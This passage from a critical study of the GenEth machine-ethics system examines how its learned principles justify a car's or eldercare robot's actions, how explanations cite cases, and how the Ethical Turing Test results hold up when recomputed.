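With only six actions, the robot could avoid most of the trouble by comparing all 15 pairs in both directions, which takes almost no computing time. It could discard any action that is worse than another on at least one duty and better on none, then keep those that no remaining action strictly beats. In the lane-keeping example, this would leave only keeping to the center. If the preferences form a circle, every action is strictly worse than another, so no action would be left and the robot would detect that its principle had failed. It could then notify a person instead of acting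 on an arbitrary ranking.

It would be better to find such failures before anyone deploys the robot. A program could search the possible scores for circles and gaps and present each one to the ethicist as a new dilemma. GenEth's published checks look for contradictions between pairs of cases, but a circle involves three pairs, no two of which contradict each other. The ethicist would have to say which of the three preferences is wrong, and GenEth could learn from the answer in the usual way.

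## How cited cases are meant to justify an action

The final step of the method, as described on the project website, Machine Ethics, is to install the principle in a system "to determine and defend ethically preferable actions". In Anderson and Anderson's account, the defense would begin by finding the clause of the principle that ranked the robot's action above an alternative. That clause came from particular cases whose verdicts ethicists agreed on, and their agreement is meant to justify the action by analogy.

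The Andersons present this as one advantage of explicit principles, but it combines several claims. People may be able to read a rule whose cases give little support to a new verdict, and the driver or patient may be unable to understand or contest a verdict that good cases support.

### What GenEth displays

GenEth shows an ethicist the first parts of this chain while the principle is still being built. It translates each clause into plain language and puts it on its own tab, which Anderson and Anderson say is meant "to increase transparency". Below the tabs, a graph connects each case to its features, each feature to its duty, and each case to the clause it satisfies. The ethicist can click on any of these to inspect or edit it. The graph draws on a triplestore, a database of three-part statements such as "Case 2 has the feature staying in lane". To see the support for a clause, the ethicist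 can display every case that makes it true.

The origin of a case is harder to trace than the case itself. Anderson and Anderson say that people can trace both, but the graph they describe covers only cases, features, duties and clauses. It doesn't record who agreed on a case or how many ethicists considered it.

The driver slightly over the speed limit makes a good test, because none of the six training cases matches his situation. His differentials for taking control, (0, 0, −2, 2, 0) in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, satisfy only the fourth clause, and the only training case that satisfies that clause is Case 5. Written out in full, the explanation would be roughly this:

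> The car took control because this keeps to the speed limit better than leaving the driver in control, and is no worse at preventing imminent harm. Under the car's principle, an action is preferable if it is at least one degree better at keeping to the speed limit and at most one degree worse at preventing imminent harm. This clause comes from a case in which the driver greatly exceeded the limit for no apparent reason, and ethicists agreed that the car should take control.

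The explanation is short and specific, and a reader can check each step against the published principle. However, the published matching of cases to clauses mixes up Cases 1 and 5. A car that relied on this matching would justify taking control by citing a case in which the ethicists wanted it to leave the driver alone.

### Whether people can read the rule

The claim that people can read a GenEth principle is well supported. A reader of the 2014 paper can work out by hand what the driving principle recommends and see that its first clause favors better lane-keeping regardless of the danger. Few other learning methods would let a reader find such a fault without the software.

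To understand a verdict, someone has to read the clause that supports it and also check that no clause accepts the reverse, because the principle can accept two actions in both orders. In the speeding example, that check depends on the fifth clause, which the explanation above omits. That clause's speed bound is partly arbitrary, and a looser one would also accept leaving the driver alone.

The number of checks grows with the number of actions and clauses. The eldercare robot has six actions and ten clauses. When its patient refuses a drug, it ranks warning him first. To show that warning is strictly better than each of the other five actions, five clauses must hold and 50 checks must fail. A computer can do this instantly, but a tab that displays one clause at a time doesn't show that the other clauses matter.

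The clauses also refer to degrees, which mean little to someone who doesn't know how the robot assigns them. For example, a nurse who reads "at least one degree better on harm" can't tell from it whether a missed vitamin counts. That depends on the decision tree that supplies the scores, and GenEth's tabs don't display the tree.

### Whether the cases support the new verdict

A case strongly supports a new verdict, without any analogy, if the new action does at least as well on every duty as the preferable action did in that case. For example, if the car should take over from a driver who is far above the speed limit, it should also take over from one who is driving just as fast and weaving between lanes.

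The driver slightly over the limit is different because taking control has a speed differential of 4 in Case 5 but only 2 here, with the same loss of autonomy. Someone could agree that a car should stop flagrant speeding and still object to it taking control when the driver is only a few miles an hour over the limit. The ethicists' agreement about Case 5 doesn't settle this case, because they were judging more serious speeding. The last sentence of the explanation is probably the most persuasive, but it gives the verdict the least support.

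The fourth clause covers 5,400 combinations of differentials, but only 375 of them are at least as high as Case 5 on every duty. For the other 93 percent, Case 5 supports the verdict only through a resemblance that no ethicist has judged. An explanation that gives only a clause and its cases leaves out the Andersons' warning that such verdicts are provisional.

The resemblance can be very poor, as the example of the driver avoiding a cyclist shows. If he swerves two degrees out of his lane, the differentials for taking control are (0, 2, −2, 0, −4). GenEth would support taking control by citing Case 2, the weaving driver with nothing ahead, whose differentials are (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The two cases match on every duty except preventing harm, where they differ by four degrees. The cited case therefore lacks the only fact that matters, that someone is in the way.

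The principle also accepts leaving the driver in control, so the car could cite a clause and at least one agreed case for either action. Someone who heard only one explanation would have no reason to suspect that the other existed. The explanation for leaving the driver in control would cite Cases 3, 4 and 6, which could be confusing because the car should take control in two of them. Those cases are relevant because the preferable action in each prevents harm, but a driver would need some help to see this.

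GenEth could show which analogies are weak with a simple subtraction. For each cited case, it could list the duties on which the new action does worse than that case's preferable action. The slightly speeding driver's explanation would include "two degrees less improvement on speed than in the cited case", and the cyclist's would include "four degrees worse on harm". If a cited case had no such gaps, the program could report that the case fully supports the verdict.

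The program could also cite the negative cases, which show why a clause has limits. For example, the harm condition in the fourth clause keeps that clause from justifying a takeover on the hospital run. This is useful for a driver to know, especially one with his own emergency. But GenEth displays only the cases that satisfy a clause, so it doesn't show the hospital run.

### Casuistry and case retrieval

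Anderson and Anderson describe casuistry, an older way of using cases in ethics, as the branch of applied ethics that avoids principles and resolves new dilemmas by comparing them with earlier ones on which people agree. A casuist has to argue openly that the new situation resembles the old one. In CPB, the principle is used to choose the action before anyone looks up a case, and a case counts as support if it satisfies the same clause of the principle, even if another case is as close or closer to the new situation.

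The Andersons regard most earlier attempts to build ethical machines as casuistry to some degree. One extreme, in their view, is Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki's work on statistics about ethical intuitions, drawn from the whole web. Bruce McLaren's program for engineering ethics is closer to traditional casuistry. Given a new dilemma, it predicts which stored principles and cases are relevant and leaves the judgment to people. Robots have to act, so some designs let the retrieved case guide the choice. Chen, Arkin and colleagues do this in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, using cases from several ethical frameworks because people don't agree on a single correct moral theory.

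Retrieval would give a different explanation for the driver slightly over the limit. The table lists the three training cases closest to his, measured by the sum of the differences on all five duties. Each row shows the differentials for taking control relative to leaving the driver alone.

| Situation | Agreed action | Differentials for taking control | Difference from the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
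| New case: slightly over the limit | None yet | (0, 0, −2, 2, 0) | – |
| Case 1: moves into a clear lane | Leave | (0, 0, −2, 0, 0) | 2, on speed |
| Case 3: speeding to a hospital | Leave | (0, 0, −2, 2, −2) | 2, on harm |
| Case 5: far over the limit | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | 2, on speed |

The three cases are equally close, and in two of them the car should leave the driver alone. A retrieval program would therefore show the question as disputed, whereas GenEth gives a verdict with one supporting case. Showing the dispute more accurately reflects how little the ethicists have settled.

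Retrieval is also problematic because someone has to define closeness. If a degree of speed counts twice as much as a degree of harm, the hospital run becomes the single closest case, and it is a bad precedent for a driver with no emergency. Choosing such weights is an ethical judgment, which can be as hard to see in a similarity score as in a decision tree. Anderson and Anderson object that case-based reasoning would not produce the distilled account of ethical decisions that they want. This is a fair reason to infer a rule, since people can criticize a rule before it causes harm, but it doesn't justify leaving out cases that support the opposite action. A car could choose by the principle and still list the closest cases on both sides.

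### An agent that could not explain its choices

The 2014 and 2015 papers describe explanations that an explicit principle makes possible, but the eldercare robot did not produce them. In a paper written with two of the robot's designers, Liao and colleagues state that the version then in use "cannot provide explanations about why an action is taken" because much of the agent's knowledge was informal and implicit. This knowledge included how perceptions affect the scores, what the scores imply about each action, which clauses decided a comparison, and which cases those clauses came from.

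This appears to conflict with Dennis and Fisher, who write that GenEth can explain its decisions by stating how two options compared on each ethical feature and then referring to the principle to justify the choice. The two descriptions are compatible if the information for an explanation existed but the robot had no component to assemble it. Dennis and Fisher's version also leaves out the cases behind the principle, so it covers only part of the justification that the Andersons intended.

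Liao and colleagues built the missing component with formal argumentation, a method for drawing conclusions from conflicting information. A program constructs arguments that rest on assumptions. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. The program then looks for a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together counter every attack from outside the set. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, so there is one argument that Nixon was a pacifist and another that he wasn't. Each attacks the other, and a person could reasonably accept either one but not both.

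For the robot, the program constructs two kinds of argument. One kind supports an action by assuming that its duty scores are acceptable. The other kind opposes an action by citing a second action and a clause that ranks the second at least as high. Liao and colleagues apply this to the patient who has refused his drug. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty in that situation, so the program constructs no arguments for them. The other four actions each have one argument in favor, and there are six arguments against:

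| Action | Arguments against it |
|---|---|
| Warn | None |
| Notify | Warning ranks higher (clause 5) |
| Seek task | Warning ranks higher (clause 7); notifying ranks higher (clause 7) |
| Charge | Warning ranks higher (clause 7); notifying ranks higher (clause 7); seeking a task ranks higher (clause 4) |

Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the program accepts it, along with the three arguments that use warning to defeat the other actions. These also defeat the remaining arguments in the table, because each of those assumes that notifying or seeking a task is acceptable. Warning is the only action left, and the surviving arguments are the explanation for choosing it.

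A user could then ask why the robot didn't charge its battery. Liao and colleagues answer that warning satisfies the duty to minimize harm by one degree, which is preferable to satisfying readiness by one degree, even though warning violates the patient's autonomy by one degree. They leave out the duty to do the patient good because both actions violate it equally. This answer is much clearer than a list of ten clauses, but it omits the important fact that charging scores −1 on harm. The two actions therefore differ by two degrees on harm, and one of those degrees comes from charging's violation of that duty.

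The method improves on a plain list of clauses and cases because it includes the arguments against each action. In the cyclist example, the arguments for taking control and for leaving the driver alone would attack each other, as the two arguments about Nixon do. The driver would then learn from the explanation that the principle allows either action and that the car had no ethical reason for its choice.

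The rule that an action must satisfy at least one duty to get an argument can produce a wrong explanation. An action that satisfies no duty can still be the preferred one, although Liao and colleagues say such actions are less preferable from the start. Suppose the robot can either seek a task, with the scores it has in this example, or wait, which scores 0 on every duty. Waiting is one degree better on readiness and on harm, and one degree worse on good. Clause 7 accepts waiting over seeking a task, and no clause accepts the reverse, so the robot should wait. But waiting satisfies no duty, so there is no argument for it and nothing attacks the argument for seeking a task. The program would then justify seeking a task, even though the robot had rejected it.

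This contradicts the paper's proof that the justified actions are exactly those the robot could rank first. The problem doesn't affect the published example because reminding and engaging rank last there anyway. An easy fix is for the program to construct an argument for every action, as Liao and colleagues already propose for situations in which no action satisfies any duty.

### What the arguments add about perceptions and scores

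Liao and colleagues also let the robot explain some of its beliefs. In the example of the conflicting battery readings, the low reading attacks the argument that the battery is full, and the report of an abnormal battery defeats the only counterattack. The robot can then explain that it believes the battery is low because nothing successfully opposes that reading.

This could be more useful to a caregiver than an explanation of the ethics. If a robot ignores a patient because it wrongly believes its battery is nearly empty, the caregiver can find the cause by tracing that belief, since the principle isn't at fault. Designers could add similar rules for other perceptions. For example, "I'll take it later" might count against concluding that a patient has refused his medication.

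The duty scores are also more visible, since every explanation includes them, but they remain unexplained. For example, the program gives no reason why warning scores 1 on harm or why seeking a task is the only action that does the patient good. The word "assumption" could also mislead, because it suggests that someone could challenge a score. In this framework, no argument can conclude that a score is wrong, and only another action that the principle ranks at least as high can attack an action's scores.

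The explanation also omits cases, so the robot can cite clause 7 for warning the patient but can't cite a case that supports clause 7. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally represented the relation between a principle and the cases behind it, and they leave this for future work. The most developed explanation of a CPB robot's choices therefore lacks the cases that distinguish case-supported principle-based behavior from an ordinary set of rules.

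### Whether a user can understand or contest the decision

Dennis and Fisher point out that people may tolerate an unexplained detour from a satellite navigation system but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. They distinguish between inspecting a machine's rules in advance, asking it to justify a decision afterward, and reconstructing what happened after something goes wrong. Publishing the robot's principle lets people inspect its rules in advance. Reconstructing what happened also requires a record of the robot's perceptions and scores at the time, since the same principle would produce different choices from different scores.

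An ethicist who thinks the car should tolerate mild speeding can contest the verdict by entering that case in GenEth and letting the program learn a new principle. A patient in a care home can only ask for the reason, and a reply about harm and autonomy may not address his complaint. He might think that missing the drug is harmless, which disputes a score, or that no small harm justifies reporting him, which disputes a clause that sets no limit on the loss of autonomy. The robot could record such objections and send them to the ethicists as possible new cases, which would give patients some influence over the principle.

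It is unclear whether patients would understand the explanations. There appear to be no user studies of GenEth's explanations or of the arguments that Liao and colleagues generate. Liao and colleagues expect that a system able to argue for its actions will earn more trust. They cite a 1995 study of expert systems by Ye and Johnson, which found that justifications changed users' attitudes more than other explanations, such as a trace of the program's steps. But a change in attitude is weak evidence of understanding, since a fluent justification for a bad decision might also make people more willing to accept it.

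The closest relevant study is *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), which concerns a different system. Users suggest changes to a robot's plan, and the system explains why the robot chose its own plan over the user's alternative. These contrastive explanations helped people in the study understand the robot's ethical principles. This is encouraging for CPB, because its principles compare pairs of actions and so suit questions about why a robot chose one action over another.

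CPB explanations would also combine a rule with an example. *Evaluating XAI*, a set of notes on a comparison between rules and examples, reports that rules helped people identify the factor that decided the system's advice, but that neither rules nor examples enabled them to predict what the system would do next. According to the notes, rules also do little to convince people that the advice is correct. If this carries over to robots, a patient might learn that harm was the deciding duty but still not know when the robot would report him.

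Researchers could test this with the published driving principle. They could show people a few decisions, each with its clause and cases, and then ask what the car would do in a new situation. They could also use the swerve around the cyclist, telling half the participants that the car took control and the other half that it didn't, and giving each group the clause and cases for the action it was told about. If both groups found their explanations equally convincing, the cited cases would be persuading people without helping them judge the decision.

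## What the Ethical Turing Test measured and found

The Andersons' main evidence that GenEth's principles are sound is a test they call the Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered written dilemmas, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) matched GenEth's. In their 2014 paper, the Andersons call this result promising, but in the abstract they make the stronger claim that the test verified the principles.

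### The questions and the answers

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminding, treatment reconsideration (whether to try again to change a patient's mind), search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a separate principle for each domain. Seventeen of the questions repeated cases from its training: four on medication, four on treatment, three on search and rescue, and six on driving. The other 11 were new to the program.

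One of the five ethicists also served as the project's own ethicist.

| Ethicist | Disagreements with GenEth | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The project's ethicist | 0 of 28 | 100% |
| First outside ethicist | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Second outside ethicist | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Third outside ethicist | 4 of 28 | 86% |
| Fourth outside ethicist | 7 of 28 | 75% |

Two errors in the 2014 paper make these results harder to follow. Anderson and Anderson describe 28 questions "in each of the four domains", which would mean 112 questions and 560 answers. Five ethicists would give 140 answers only if there were 28 questions in total. They also list "Ethicist 3" twice, first with three disagreements and then with four, and never mention an Ethicist 5. The five counts add up to the reported total of 17 disagreements, so probably only the labels are wrong. Anderson and Anderson repeat both errors in 2015, but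 they no longer call the 140 answers "questions", as they did in 2014.

### Recomputing the result

The project's ethicist was hardly an independent judge. Without that person's 28 answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85 percent.

The published totals also show how the outside ethicists were divided. All five agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11, so each of those 11 had either one or two dissenters. One dissenter each would make 11 disagreements. There were 17, so six of the questions must have had a second dissenter. The project's ethicist never dissented, which leaves this division among the other four:

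| Outside ethicists who agreed with GenEth | Questions | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 17 | 68 |
| Three | 5 | 15 |
| Two | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 28 | 95 |

On six of the 28 questions, the ethicists split three to two with the project's ethicist in the majority, so the outside ethicists were evenly divided. Anderson and Anderson still treat the majority view on all 28 questions as a consensus.

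The table shows that 95 was the highest score any program could have reached with these four ethicists. GenEth gave the majority's answer on 22 questions, and on the other six no answer could have matched more than two ethicists. The missing 15 percent therefore comes entirely from disagreement among the ethicists, so GenEth did better than it would seem from the percentage.

However, if each question had only two possible answers, a program that reversed GenEth's answers to all six split questions would also have scored 95. The outside ethicists' answers give no reason to prefer GenEth's verdicts on those questions.

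The 85 percent can also be compared with how often the outside ethicists agreed with one another. Four people form six pairs, so 28 questions allow 168 comparisons. Again assuming two possible answers, all six pairs agree on each of the 17 unanimous questions, three pairs agree on each of the 5 that split three to one, and two pairs agree on each of the 6 that split evenly. That makes 102 + 15 + 12 = 129 agreements, or 77 percent, so GenEth agreed with the outside ethicists more often than they agreed with one another. Part of this advantage comes automatically from siding with the majority, but GenEth did have to find the majority's answer.

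The project's ethicist gave the same answer as GenEth to every question, so the outside ethicists agreed with that ethicist exactly as often as they agreed with the program. The 85 percent therefore measures how widely other ethicists share one person's judgments as much as it measures GenEth. The program's own contribution was to reproduce that person's judgments on questions it had not trained on.

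### Training questions and new questions

GenEth's principles always fit their training cases, so its answers to the 17 training questions were bound to match the verdicts it was trained on. Those questions could test only whether outside ethicists accept those verdicts. The other 11 questions were new, so they could test whether a principle extends correctly to other cases.

Anderson and Anderson's written results do not give separate figures for new and training questions, but the totals limit what those figures could be. If all 17 disagreements concerned new questions, the outside ethicists would have agreed with GenEth in 27 of 44 answers to those questions, or 61 percent. If all 17 concerned training questions, agreement would be 100 percent on new questions and 75 percent on training questions (51 of 68 answers).

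If there were many disagreements about new questions, the principles extend poorly to untested cases. If there were many about training questions, GenEth learned from cases on which ethicists don't agree, even though the Andersons require agreement before using a case for training. If the rate was about the same in both groups, both problems exist in a milder form.

The project's ethicist agreed with GenEth on all 11 new questions, which Anderson and Anderson call reassuring. Tossing a coin to choose between two answers would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of matching all 11, so luck is a poor explanation. But before GenEth's principle can be applied to a question written in English, someone has to score both actions on every duty, and Anderson and Anderson do not identify who did this for the new questions. If it was the project's ethicist, the program's input already included much of that person's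 judgment.

The answers to the two new driving questions depend heavily on these scores. In one, the driver is "mildly exceeding the speed limit". If taking control scores 1 on speed and leaving the driver alone scores −1, taking control is preferable under the principle. But someone might reasonably consider mild speeding less serious and score the two actions 0 and −1. Each action is then preferable to the other under the principle, so it gives no single answer. Anderson and Anderson do not say which scores they used or how they would have marked a tie. If the program's answer was to take control, at least two of the four outside ethicists thought a car should overrule a driver for mild speeding.

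The other new question is the hay-bale case without any mention of a car close behind. The driver is alone, there is hay ahead, and he starts to brake. If he can stop safely by himself, the two actions differ only in how well they respect his autonomy. The differentials are then the same as in Case 1, where the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. GenEth would therefore treat the question as a repeat of a training case, even though an ethicist would see a different situation. Its answer would be guaranteed, so the question would not test whether the principle extends to new cases.

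### Baselines and the missing pass mark

A machine passes the Ethical Turing Test if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists' answers. Anderson and Anderson do not specify the number in either their 2014 or 2015 paper. A sensible pass mark would depend on how high a machine could score without a good principle.

Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get half the questions right on average. A program that always intervened could do better. In the published training cases, notifying the overseer is preferable in three of the four medication cases, and taking control is preferable in four of the six driving cases. Always intervening would therefore get seven of these ten cases right without any ethical reasoning. Its score on the whole test would depend on the other 18 questions, but a fair baseline could be well above 50 percent.

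The test also didn't compare GenEth with another system. Fixed weights, for example, would get the same score as GenEth's clauses on those ten verdicts, so an informative comparison would need questions on which the two methods can differ, such as one about mild speeding. With only 11 new questions across four domains, such a comparison would rest on very few answers.

Five ethicists are also too few to estimate how ethicists in general would respond. If the four outsiders were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average ethicist's agreement on these questions would be about 74 to 96 percent. Anderson and Anderson do not report how they chose the ethicists, and people who already knew and liked the project might have been more likely to take part.

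### From Turing's test to a count of matches

The test is named after one that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as an alternative to defining intelligence. In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Anderson and Anderson credit their version to a 2000 paper by the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*.

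The online discussion *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest* quotes a passage from that paper. Allen, Varner and Zinser first consider a moral Turing test that restricts the conversation to morality. The machine passes if interrogators can't identify it more often than chance. They hoped this could bypass disagreements about ethical standards, as Turing had bypassed disagreements about what intelligence is.

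They then consider a version about conduct. The interrogator reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But a machine might be identifiable because it consistently behaves *better* than people, and it would be strange to fail it for that. In their final version, the comparative moral Turing test, the interrogator therefore judges whether one of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if it is not rated the less moral one.

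The Andersons' test resembles these proposals less than its name suggests. Ethicists answer the same questions as the program, and their answers are the standard for marking it. There is no interrogator or human competitor, and the program's identity is not hidden. Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted a test that would not require anyone to settle on an ethical standard first, so marking the program against the ethicists' answers reverses their purpose. The comparative version was also motivated by the possibility that a machine might do better than a human, but in the Andersons' test, if GenEth gave a better answer than an ethicist, it would count as a mismatch.

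The Andersons' version, however, takes few resources to run, is easy to repeat and score, and suits a program that can't hold a conversation. A clearer name for the test would be a measure of agreement between a principle and a panel.

The comparative version has since become practical for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports on a test by the psychologist Eyal Aharoni, based on Turing's idea, in which people rated moral answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and preferred the AI's. Readers may prefer a fluent explanation even if the judgment behind it is ordinary, which is less of a risk when ethicists only choose between two actions. Raters could test GenEth in a similar way by comparing its verdicts with an outside ethicist's without being told which were which.

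### Whether matching verdicts shows ethical competence

Philosophers disagree about whether any test of this kind can show that a machine is moral. Bohn defended a purely behavioral test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024). Diane Proudfoot objected the same year that behavior alone is a poor test of moral agency, and Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

A principle can give good guidance whether or not the machine using it is a moral agent, just as a hospital protocol can be useful without understanding anything. But the Andersons invite objections about moral agency when they present the test as a way to decide whether the term "ethical" can apply to a machine. The test is easier to defend as a check on a principle.

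Correct verdicts may not be enough even for that purpose. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that the moral Turing test is an insufficient way to evaluate an autonomous system because it relies on imitation, which leaves room for deception and poor reasoning. They propose verification instead, meaning that designers should build a system whose decisions follow explicit norms so that people can check in advance how it will behave.

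Anyone can read GenEth's clauses, so the worry about deception hardly applies to it, but the worry about poor reasoning does. The principle learned from the first four driving cases would have earned a perfect score on a test containing only those cases, yet it would have left the driver in control when he was about to hit a pedestrian.

GenEth suits the kind of checking that Arnold and Scheutz recommend, since a computer can find faults such as the tie in the cyclist example. None of the eight driving questions involves a conflict between lane-keeping and someone's safety, so the principle could have scored perfectly on the test without anyone noticing the tie.

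Verification can't replace ethicists, however. Someone still has to decide whether a car should take control from a driver who is mildly speeding, and the best use of an expert panel would be to judge doubtful cases like this. The 2014 test used the panel mostly to confirm verdicts the program had already learned.

Thomas and Hussain (2023) raise a different objection in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, arguing that the various versions of the test measure how well a machine talks about morality, while morality is mainly about what an agent does. The objection seems unfair to the comparative version, in which the interrogator reads about actual conduct. It applies more directly to the Ethical Turing Test, which involves no action.

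This gap matters more because Anderson and Anderson recommend the test in their 2015 paper as the way to validate principles for case-supported principle-based behavior. A robot guided by a principle has to notice what is happening, score several actions and rank them. The ethicists judged only pairs of actions in situations that someone had already described, so the test didn't measure whether a robot would recognize a refusal, or whether its ranking of six actions would be circular. The test also didn't cover the later eldercare robot's principle.

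A moral Turing test can still be useful to people building a machine. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, use the idea to guide the design of ethical robots, which is closer to the Andersons' own defense of their test.

### The score as a measure of improvement

Anderson and Anderson argue that the test provides evidence of incremental improvement, because the number of matches should rise as a principle gets better. This is a reasonable aim. For example, the driving principle's score on the six training questions would have risen from four when it was learned from four cases to six when it was learned from all six.

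However, GenEth always matches a verdict it has trained on, so a rise of this kind is automatic. The test can measure real improvement only on questions kept out of the training. If the Andersons used one ethicist's objection to correct a principle, they would need a new question about a similar situation to learn whether the correction works more widely.

The 2014 test also left no room for improvement, because GenEth's score of 123 was the highest possible for a program that gives one answer per question, given the same questions and ethicists' answers. A principle that correctly resolved a dilemma against the majority would have scored lower. Future tests would need harder questions on which GenEth sometimes gives an answer that most ethicists reject.

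Anderson and Anderson also suggest raising the score by rewording the questions so that they "more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". This would sometimes be justified. An ethicist who overlooks the car close behind in the hay-bale question has answered a different question from the one GenEth answered, and clearer wording would remove a false disagreement.

The same change could also hide a real disagreement. Suppose an ethicist thinks a car should leave a mild speeder alone because constant interference would make people switch the system off. GenEth's five driving duties don't cover that concern, and a question that emphasizes the speed limit and the driver's autonomy would lead the ethicist away from it. The score might then rise even though the principle was no better.

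The count of matches doesn't distinguish among these possibilities, but the Andersons could have done so by asking each dissenter for a reason. With only 17 disagreements, this would have taken little time. A misread question needs new wording, a different view of how much harm is at stake needs new scores, and a consideration that GenEth lacks needs a new feature.

### How later tests compare

The problems with this design persist in more recent evaluations. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examined 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In all but one, researchers asked the models for verdicts, and in 52 of the 69 (75 percent), they compared the models' judgments with a reference standard such as the answers of experts or the public. They asked for justifications in only 33.

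Snoswell and colleagues mainly criticize what they call moral packaging. Almost all of the papers used scenarios in which someone had already selected and highlighted the morally relevant facts. They counted only one that gave models a stream of raw information and had them extract those facts themselves. They argue that tests with preselected facts miss moral sensitivity, the ability to notice what matters in a messy situation.

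For GenEth's test questions, someone first chose which facts to mention to the ethicists, then reduced those facts to scores for the program. The Andersons could rightly reply that GenEth is supposed to weigh considerations that people have identified, so it should not fail for not finding them itself. That defense does not extend to a robot in a care home, which has to get those considerations from its sensors and stored instructions. The suggested rewording would make the test even less like that task.

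Snoswell and colleagues also question the use of a single correct answer when reasonable people disagree. They recommend assessing whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning that it falls within acceptable moral limits, but only 10 of the 69 papers did so. GenEth would do well by a simple version of this standard, because at least half of the outside ethicists agreed with the program on each of the 28 questions. The standard is also more lenient, since either answer would pass on the six evenly split questions.

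Only three of the papers tested whether a model can recognize that it needs more information. Such a test may be the most useful addition for GenEth. An ethicist who reads that a driver is mildly speeding might want to know whether there are children near the road or an emergency in the car before answering. Neither a multiple-choice question with two actions nor the principle allows a request for more information. If the test had let ethicists answer "it depends" and write what it depends on, their replies could have identified missing features as well as disagreements.

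## Whether ethicists agree and whether the method carries across domains

GenEth learns from dilemmas that ethicists have already settled, so the method depends on a supply of them. The Andersons' argument that the supply exists appears in nearly the same words in several of their papers. It has three premises:

- Ethicists agree on the relevant features and the right action in many particular cases.
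- People are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.
- Machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

The Andersons conclude that consensus is likely to emerge in many areas where autonomous systems will work, such as eldercare and assisted driving. Where consensus is unlikely, they would not let machines make decisions.

### How the Andersons established a consensus

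Ethics may look more divided than it is because people discuss the hard issues and seldom mention the ones they have resolved. Anderson and Anderson compare this to the news, where disasters crowd out good stories. Their explanation is plausible. No journal would publish an article on whether a care robot may ignore a resident calling for help, because hardly anyone disputes the answer.

GenEth learns little from easy cases. Ethicists agree on what to do about a driver far over the speed limit, but that doesn't settle what to do about one slightly over it, where they are more likely to disagree. Consensus is least likely in the cases that would most help set a principle's bounds.

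The Andersons also use the word "consensus" loosely. In 2013, they wrote that their earlier medical principle was correct according to a consensus of ethicists, but its verdicts came from a book by two ethicists and from the project's own ethicist. In a 2014 paper, they wrote that a consensus of ethicists determines GenEth's training verdicts, but they did not explain how one was reached for the driving cases. Later in that paper, they count any majority of a five-person panel as a consensus.

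That panel disagreed most about treatment reconsideration. Anderson and Anderson respond that this is a sensitive area where people are less likely to use an autonomous system. This defense is awkward, since they began with this dilemma in 2006 partly because they thought medical ethicists agreed so well. In an interview printed in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson still describes it as a dilemma "where the ethics is clear".

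### Who counts as an ethicist

The Andersons want applied ethicists who know the domain in question. Ethics "requires much study and experience", as they wrote in their 2007 article *Machine Ethics*, even though it looks easy because everyone makes ethical decisions daily. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson adds that most people's intuitive approach is partial and inconsistent and covers too few of the factors involved.

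This is a good reason to ask ethicists which features matter and whether someone has treated like cases alike, but a weaker reason to trust their verdict when two acknowledged duties conflict. No test can show that an ethicist misjudged the weight of a duty the way a biopsy can show that a doctor misjudged a tumor. GenEth relies on ethicists for both kinds of judgment.

Agreement can also come from shared training. Medical ethicists discuss cases in terms of Beauchamp and Childress's principles partly because their textbooks do. Agreement among five ethicists who learned from the same books is weaker evidence than agreement among five from different traditions. The 2014 paper doesn't report the panel members' specialties, countries or philosophical views, so it is hard to tell whether their agreement came from shared training.

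### Whether people agree more about machines

The Andersons assert that people agree more readily about how machines should treat them than about how people should treat each other, but they don't present evidence. There is a reasonable argument for the claim. A nurse has a family and a right to go home after her shift, and people disagree about how much she should sacrifice for a patient. A robot has no such claims, and Michael Anderson explains in the interview that even its duty to maintain itself exists so that it can keep fulfilling its duties to its user.

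However, many dilemmas for machines are conflicts between people. When a robot decides whether to report that a patient refused a drug, the patient's wish for privacy competes with the overseer's responsibility for him. Replacing a nurse with a robot doesn't settle that conflict and may create another. A patient might accept a nurse mentioning his refusal to a colleague but object to a device in his bedroom doing the same.

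The 2014 test seems to fit the premise, because its dilemma about a human worker was the most contested of the four. But that dilemma also differed from the others in what was at stake. A better test would give two groups of ethicists the same dilemma, with a nurse in one version and a robot in the other, and compare the level of agreement within each group.

### What a machine should do when ethicists disagree

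The Andersons have worded their restriction on machines in different ways. In their paper on healthcare agents, they call it unwise to let machines work in a whole domain where ethicists can't reach a consensus. In the 2014 GenEth paper, they would keep machines from making decisions where there is "genuine disagreement", a wording that might allow a designer to dismiss a dissenter as confused. In 2015, they removed that loophole by requiring a consensus "at present". At least one ethicist dissented on 11 of the test's 28 questions, so a strict reading of that requirement would rule out many of the decisions the Andersons consider settled.

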